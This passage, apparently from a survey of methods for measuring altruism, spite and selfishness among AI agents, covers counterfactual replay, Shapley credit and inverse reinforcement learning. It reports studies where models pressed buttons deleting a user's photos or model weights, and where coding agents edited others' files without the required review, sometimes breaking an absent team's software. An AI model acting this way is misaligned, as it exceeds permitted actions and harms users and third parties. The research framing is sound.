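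*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) describes a related experiment in which Qwen 2.5 models could cause harm for no gain and usually at no stated cost to themselves. The models could press buttons described as deleting a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights, and did so in 0–5% of trials. After the researchers fine-tuned the models or added an internal signal extracted from sentences about pain, the rate rose to 51–94%, even when the button offered nothing in return. Deleting the photos harms the user and leaves the model's position unchanged, so it isn't spite as the table defines it. The harm exists only in the button's description. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, so they can't explain the change.

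### Favours between coding agents

In a coding task, researchers can measure an action's effects by running tests on the software. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave two agents separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each agent scored points only for its own tests. One agent's tasks required changes to files that the other owned. Such changes were supposed to go through a reviewer, who was unavailable for most of the experiment. The owner could make the changes itself, which the researchers call a favour. The owner never needed anything from the other agent, so it could not expect a favour in return.

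The four models tested did favours on between 29% and 70% of tasks. The agent that needed the change could almost never finish without a favour, so it clearly benefited. The owners passed at least 96% of their own tests. When the researchers told agents running GPT-6 Luna to edit only the files their own tasks required, the favours stopped and the owners' success stayed at 100%. The favours therefore seem not to have reduced the owners' task reward, so they count as help at no cost rather than altruism.

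They did use up turns, the limited number of steps an agent can take on a task. Choudhury and colleagues cut the number of turns to see whether the same model would still help.

| Helper's turns per task | Told to help? | Tasks with a favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | No | 86% |
| 8 | No | 43% |
| 4 | No | 0% |
| 4 | Yes | 87% |

With four turns and no instruction, the owners did no favours but still passed 98% of their own tests. The last row shows that four turns were enough to do a favour, so without the instruction the agents apparently put their own tasks first when turns were scarce. However, spending a turn on someone else's task doesn't in itself reduce the helper's reward. Help given with only four turns is altruistic only if it makes the helper fail more of its own tests, so one would have to compare the helper's scores with and without the instruction.

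Some favours also harmed a third party. In certain tasks, the most obvious way to make the requested change would break software belonging to a team that was not part of the conversation. To measure this harm, Choudhury and colleagues undid only the favour. If the absent team's failing tests then passed, the favour had caused the failure. By this measure, 43.7% of the favours on those tasks harmed that team, even though a safe way to make the change always existed. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and between 25% and 75% for the other three models.

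Such a favour doesn't fit a single label because it helps the agent that asked for it and harms the absent team, while the helper loses nothing. If a study measured only the two agents' scores, the favour would appear purely helpful.

The harm seems to have been largely an unnoticed side effect. The agents normally got no information about the absent team. When GPT-6 Luna received reports that traced broken tests to particular edits, the harmful share of its favours fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the share of tasks with a favour rose from 77.5% to 87%. Penalising harmful favours reduced the harmful share to 24.1%, but also made favours less common.

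### One missing payment

Huynh and colleagues also tested groups that mixed two models, in games where the catastrophe could happen. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target of 120 units, usually by each contributing 2 units per round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. This difference measures the effect of having Qwen3-235B rather than Gemini as one of the players over a whole game, including any responses by the other players.

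The reason was usually Qwen's last move. It tended to contribute 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so a group that would otherwise have reached the target of 120 exactly ended with 118. If the catastrophe has a probability of 0.9, Qwen would keep 20 units for certain by contributing the last 2, but without contributing it has only a 0.1 probability of keeping 22, an average of 2.2. Withholding the contribution lowers Qwen's average payoff by 17.8 units and that of each of the five others by 18, so it is spiteful in its effects compared with contributing. Qwen probably wasn't acting out of spite, since it skipped the last contribution just as often when the group didn't need it.

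With two Qwen players, the group would end at 116. A payment from only one would still have left the group short of the target and benefited nobody else, whereas everyone would have gained if both had paid. The effect of one payment therefore depends on the other, as it does for helpers with synergy. For this reason, Huynh and colleagues changed all of Qwen's last-round zeros to 2 together and kept every other recorded move. With this change, 92% of the 323 failed mixed games with Qwen would have reached the target.

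They call this an arithmetic counterfactual, not a tested intervention, because they changed numbers in a record without replaying the games. Keeping the other players' moves fixed is reasonable, since everyone moves at the same time in the last round and nobody can react afterwards. But it is difficult to get Qwen to pay at the end without changing what it does earlier. When Huynh and colleagues removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's groups reached the target, but Qwen's average payment over the game rose from 18.4 units to 34.7, and it earned less than before.

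## Estimates from recorded behaviour

When Huynh and colleagues changed Qwen's last payments in the record, they could keep the other players' moves the same because nobody had time to react. Most actions come earlier in an episode, and other agents respond to them. If researchers can't rerun the episode with a different action, they have to infer from the log how the other agents would have responded and how luck would have affected the result.

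### When helping only seems to pay

Suppose a log records 200 episodes in which an agent could help a neighbour. The agent started near plenty of apples in 100 episodes and near few in the other 100. Helping always reduced the agent's total by 2 apples over the episode and increased the neighbour's by 5.

| Start | Choice | Episodes | Agent's apples at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plenty | Helped | 80 | 18 |
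| Plenty | Didn't help | 20 | 20 |
| Few | Helped | 20 | 6 |
| Few | Didn't help | 80 | 8 |

Every act of helping was altruistic, but agents that helped finished with 15.6 apples on average, compared with 10.4 for agents that didn't. A researcher who compared those averages would wrongly conclude that helping gained the helper 5.2 apples and was mutually beneficial. Agents with plenty of apples helped more often and would have finished with more anyway. Having plenty of apples is therefore a confounder, a factor that affects both the choice and the result.

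Comparing only agents with the same starting position gives the right answer, a loss of 2 apples. The regression definition of cost has the same error if its formula leaves out the starting position.

Confounding is easier to control for in logs of artificial agents than in records of animals or people, because a confounder can influence an agent's choice only through the agent's input. If the log contains everything the agent observed and remembered, only the random draw that picks the action can make the agent choose differently on the same input. If that draw is independent of other chance events in the game, a researcher can fairly compare the average results of different choices on that input. This is harder with language models because their input is the whole conversation so far, and the same long conversation rarely occurs twice.

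The log also has to contain both choices, helping and refusing. Suppose two agents in the repeated helping game helped each other in every round. Because neither ever refused, the log doesn't show how a refusal would have changed later rounds. If the partner would have helped regardless, the first act of helping had an effect of $(-1, +3)$ and was altruistic. If both would have stopped helping after a refusal, the effect was $(+17, +21)$ and the act was mutually beneficial.

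Guessing the partner's strategy from its moves is unreliable in short games. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,000 ten-round records of language models' play with four standard strategies. Of the records labelled tit-for-tat, 94.6% didn't exactly fit any of the four, and the paper treats a label as showing only that the play resembles that strategy.

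### Replaying an episode with one action changed

Researchers can do more if they know, or can estimate, the agents' policies and the rules of the environment. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, write an episode as a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each event follows from earlier events and a random term:

$$S_t = f(S_{t-1}, \mathbf{A}_{t-1}, U^{S_t}), \qquad A_{i,t} = g_i(S_t, U^{A_{i,t}})$$

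Here $S_t$ is the state, $A_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s action, $\mathbf{A}_t$ is all agents' actions together, and each $U$ is a separate source of randomness. Once all the $U$ terms have values, the equations produce exactly one episode. Working out what would have happened after a different action takes three steps.

1. Work out which values of the $U$ terms could have produced the recorded episode, and how likely each is.
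2. Replace the one action, and leave every other equation as it was.
3. Replay the episode with the inferred luck, so that the agents respond to the new situation according to their policies. Repeat this for many likely values of the $U$ terms and average the results.

Let $\tau$ be the record, $G_k$ agent $k$'s recorded return, and $G_k(a_0)$ its return in a replay with the baseline action $a_0$. The effect of the recorded action on agent $k$ is then

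$$G_k - \mathbb{E}\left[G_k(a_0) \mid \tau\right]$$

The earlier measure $\Delta_k$ is an action's average effect from a given state, while this measure is its effect in one particular episode. In a simulator, researchers can make the same chance events occur in two runs by choosing the random numbers themselves, but with a recorded episode they have to infer what the chance events were.

### What the record cannot settle

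Suppose an apple grows in a certain cell with probability 0.6 if an agent has cleaned the river and 0.3 if nobody has. If an agent cleaned and an apple grew, whether it would have grown anyway depends on how the random outcomes in the two cases are related. This can't be determined from records, because nobody ever observes the same moment both with and without the cleaning.

A single random number between 0 and 1 might decide both cases, with an apple growing if the number is below 0.6 after cleaning, or below 0.3 without it. Since an apple did grow after cleaning, the number was below 0.6, and there is a 50% chance that it was also below 0.3. Cleaning then added half an apple on average. If each case has its own random number instead, the chance of an apple without cleaning was still 0.3, so cleaning added 0.7 of an apple on average. A third possibility is that the numbers that prevent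 growth after cleaning favour growth without it.

| How the luck is related | Effect of cleaning if an apple grew | Effect if no apple grew | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One number, same direction | +0.5 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Separate numbers | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| One number, opposite directions | +1 | −0.75 | +0.3 |

All three rows fit the same data. Suppose the cleaner missed 1 apple by making the trip, and a neighbour eats whatever grows in the cell. On average, cleaning has an effect of $(-1, +0.3)$, so it is altruistic. But in an episode where no apple grew, cleaning made no difference to the neighbour under the first assumption and was spiteful under the other two.

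A quantity is identifiable if the available data allow only one value for it. Triantafyllou and colleagues make the replay identifiable by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's possible values have a fixed order and a higher random number never moves the result down that order, whatever happened before. The first row of the table satisfies this condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can reproduce the probabilities of any game and set of policies they consider, so the data can neither contradict nor confirm the assumption.

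*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the assumption in the second row. It reuses the recorded luck where the replay matches the record and draws new luck where it doesn't. Both assumptions give the same average effects, but they can label a single act differently.

When the assumption is doubtful, a more cautious option is to report the range of possible effects, as *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) suggests. In the example, the range is 0.5 to 1 if an apple grew and −0.75 to 0 if none did.

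### Effects that pass through other agents

In the main example in *Agent-Specific Effects*, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but would probably have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. Treatment E might be better for the patient, or recommending it might have prompted the clinician to override it with another treatment. The case for blaming the AI is weaker if the clinician's response explains the difference.

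The agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that passes through chosen agents. To calculate it, researchers replay the episode with the action changed and note what the chosen agents do. They then restore the recorded action and replay the episode again, with the chosen agents repeating what they did in the first replay and everyone else repeating their recorded actions. The agent-specific effect is the difference between the outcome of this second replay and the recorded one.

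In the repeated helping game with a discount factor of 0.9, each agent gets a return of 20 if both always help. Suppose the actor had refused in the first round and neither agent had helped again.

| Part of the effect of refusing | On the actor | On the partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through the partner's later actions | −27 | +9 |
| Through the actor's own later actions | +9 | −27 |
| The refusal itself | +1 | −3 |
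| Total | −17 | −21 |

For the first row, the partner stops helping from the second round and the actor continues as recorded. The actor then loses 3 per round, or 27 in total after discounting, and the partner saves 1 per round, or 9 in total after discounting.

In their paper on decomposition, Triantafyllou and colleagues prove a general formula for splitting the total:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through all later actions} - \text{reverse state-specific effect}$$

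The reverse state-specific effect is the change in return from restoring only the original action in the replay with the changed action, while keeping everyone's later actions as they are in that replay. In the helping game, this lowers the actor's return from 3 to 2, a change of −1. Subtracting this from the effect through later actions, −18, gives a total effect of $-18 - (-1) = -17$. The direct effect can depend on what agents do afterwards, so the total isn't always the simpler sum of the effect through later actions and the effect the change would have had if everyone had kept to their recorded later actions.

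The effects through individual agents may not add up to their joint effect either. In simulations of sepsis treatment, their sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value to divide the joint effect among the agents. An agent's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when it joins the group, taken over every possible order of adding agents one at a time.

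In one simulated case where treatment failed, a different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. About 37 percentage points of that chance came through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and 45 through the patient's condition. The researchers suggest giving the clinician 73.5% of the blame, which leaves out the part that depended on how the AI would have reacted. A clinician new to the system might not have been able to predict the AI's reaction.

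The earlier experiments varied how far the clinician trusted the AI. The effect that the AI's actions had through the clinician fell as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. At a trust level of 0.6 out of 1, this clinician-specific effect was above 0.75 for nearly 40% of the AI actions studied. But the researchers had selected failed treatments and alternative actions that would very probably have prevented the failure, so this figure doesn't describe ordinary decisions.

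These results also depend on noise monotonicity. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that, when the outcome comes more than one step after the action, even the average agent-specific effect can't be identified without a further assumption, whether or not experiments are run. Assuming the wrong order for the possible actions could produce large errors in a small game whose workings they knew. They didn't know the right order in the sepsis simulator, but five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar overall patterns.

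The AI and the clinician share one outcome, so neither can be altruistic towards the other. A grid world in the decomposition paper allows a better test because its printed record lists each agent's penalties. A language model instructs two actors to fetch and deliver pink objects worth 180 each. In the replay, the second actor instead takes a green object worth 150 and incurs smaller penalties on the way.

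| | First actor | Second actor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded episode, second actor takes pink | 106.6 | 76.6 |
| Replay, second actor takes green | 107.0 | 92.0 |

These totals credit each delivery to the actor that made it. Following the instruction instead of taking green lowered the second actor's total by 15.4 and the first's by 0.4. Because both lost, the action is technically spiteful, although the first actor lost 0.4 only because the episode lasted two steps longer. In another printed replay, the second actor makes the same moves but earns 10 more by luck, so a single replay gives a poor estimate, and the researchers average 100 replays.

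They also tried changing the language model's instruction instead of the second actor's choice. The expected total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the second actor's response, because the language model can't act on the environment directly.

### Dividing an outcome among several actions

A result may depend on several actions by the same agent, like an attack in Gathering that takes two hits. Li and colleagues divide an agent's return among its actions, again by the Shapley value. For a set $Z$ of actions, let $f(Z)$ be the recorded return minus the return in a replay where a baseline policy chooses the actions in $Z$. With $T$ actions in the episode, the credit for the action at step $t$ is

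$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\bigl[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\bigr]$$

An action's credit is the average difference in return when a researcher replaces it with the baseline policy's choice, taken over all the orders in which the actions could be replaced one by one. The credits add up to the difference between the recorded return and the return if the baseline policy had chosen every action.

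Suppose an attack of two hits earned the attacker 2 apples and made its rival lose 4. The formula assigns each hit half the effect, $(+1, -2)$, whether replacing just one hit would undo the whole attack or none of it. Li and colleagues consider only one agent and its own reward, but a researcher can apply the same formula to the rival's return.

How credit is divided among an agent's actions depends on the baseline behaviour they are compared with. In one test, an agent took 13 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Every step received nearly equal credit when the baseline was random behaviour. When the baseline was a policy that took the shortest path and ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost none, because that policy would have taken them too. The method also needs a simulator or a fitted model of the environment, since the log doesn't record what would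 have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Inferring how much an agent values others

Researchers can also use recorded behaviour to estimate an agent's preferences. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* does this by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's actions to a reward that would explain them. In a group of $n$ agents, the model of agent $i$'s reward is

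$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

Here $r_i$ is what the agent wants for itself, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight it gives to the others' average welfare. A weight of 1 means it values their welfare as much as its own, and a weight of −1 means it values harming them as much as benefiting itself. The experiments allowed weights from −5 to 5.

It is hard to separate $\lambda_i$ from $r_i$. A cook who keeps handing over onions may like doing so or may want a colleague to finish the soup. Watching the cook work with different colleagues helps, because the cook's own tastes stay the same while the colleagues' tastes differ. The paper proves that the weights can be identified exactly if each agent appears in two groups whose behaviour differs enough. The model assumes that agents know each other's tastes and give everyone the same weight.

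In random three-player games, the best method had 2.4% of the squared error of random guessing when it used several groups, and 35.2% when it used only one.

Wrong estimates can cause harm. In one simulated kitchen study, researchers inferred what three mildly antisocial cooks wanted, then built artificial partners with chosen levels of altruism. Partners built with the best method helped the cooks about as much as intended. With a rival method, raising the intended altruism didn't improve the cooks' results and sometimes made them worse.

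In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) fitted similar weights to agents running Google's Gemini Pro. In one game, two producers each choose an output, and producing more lowers the price for both. Agent $i$ earns $x_i(15 - x_i - x_j)$, where $x_i$ is its own output and $x_j$ is the other's. Yao and colleagues modelled each agent as maximising its own payoff plus $\theta$ times the other's, minus a penalty for unequal outputs.

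Both agents first produced 5 and earned 25. One then cut its output to 4 while the other stayed at 5. Compared with producing 5 again, this had an immediate effect of $(-1, +5)$, which is altruism. If the penalty is zero, the weight that explains the choice is

$$\theta = \frac{15 - 2 \times 4 - 5}{5} = 0.4$$

The other agent later cut its output too. The fitted weights rose to 1, with both agents producing 3.75 and earning about 28.1. Near the end of the game, one agent's weight fell to 0.6, then to zero in the last round.

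This pattern looks more like investment than concern for the other agent. The model includes only the current round's payoff, so any sacrifice for later gains produces a positive $\theta$. If the first cut led the other agent to follow, it was probably mutually beneficial over the whole game. The prompt may also have contributed. In a related game, it included an explanation of how joint restraint would benefit the agents, and instructions to match low bids and punish exploitation.

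Even a correct and constant weight doesn't determine how an agent's actions affect others. Suppose an agent has $\theta = 0.4$ and doesn't care about equality or later rounds. The table compares its preferred output with repeating its previous output.

| Other agent's output | Agent's previous output | Output it now prefers | Effect (agent, other) | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −1.0, +5.0 | Altruism |
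| 3.75 | 4 | 4.875 | +2.1, −3.3 | Selfishness |

In the second row, the agent gains 2.1 and the other loses 3.3. The agent gives that loss a weight of 0.4, so it counts the loss as $0.4 \times 3.3 \approx 1.3$, which is less than its own gain, and goes ahead. The same preference therefore leads to an altruistic act in one situation and a selfish one in another.

For language models, the weight may not be constant either, so a weight fitted at one payoff scale may be wrong at another. Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change how much a player must give up for each point the other gains, so an agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum would behave the same way throughout. But Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37% to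 45%. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative.

The patients and cooks in this section are simulated, and the language models act in grid worlds or play for stated points, so none of the estimates comes from agents deployed in the real world. To estimate effects on each party in a real deployment, researchers would need each agent's full input, the probability of each action it could have taken, and the outcome for everyone affected. They would also have to decide what to count as reward for people, such as money or time saved.
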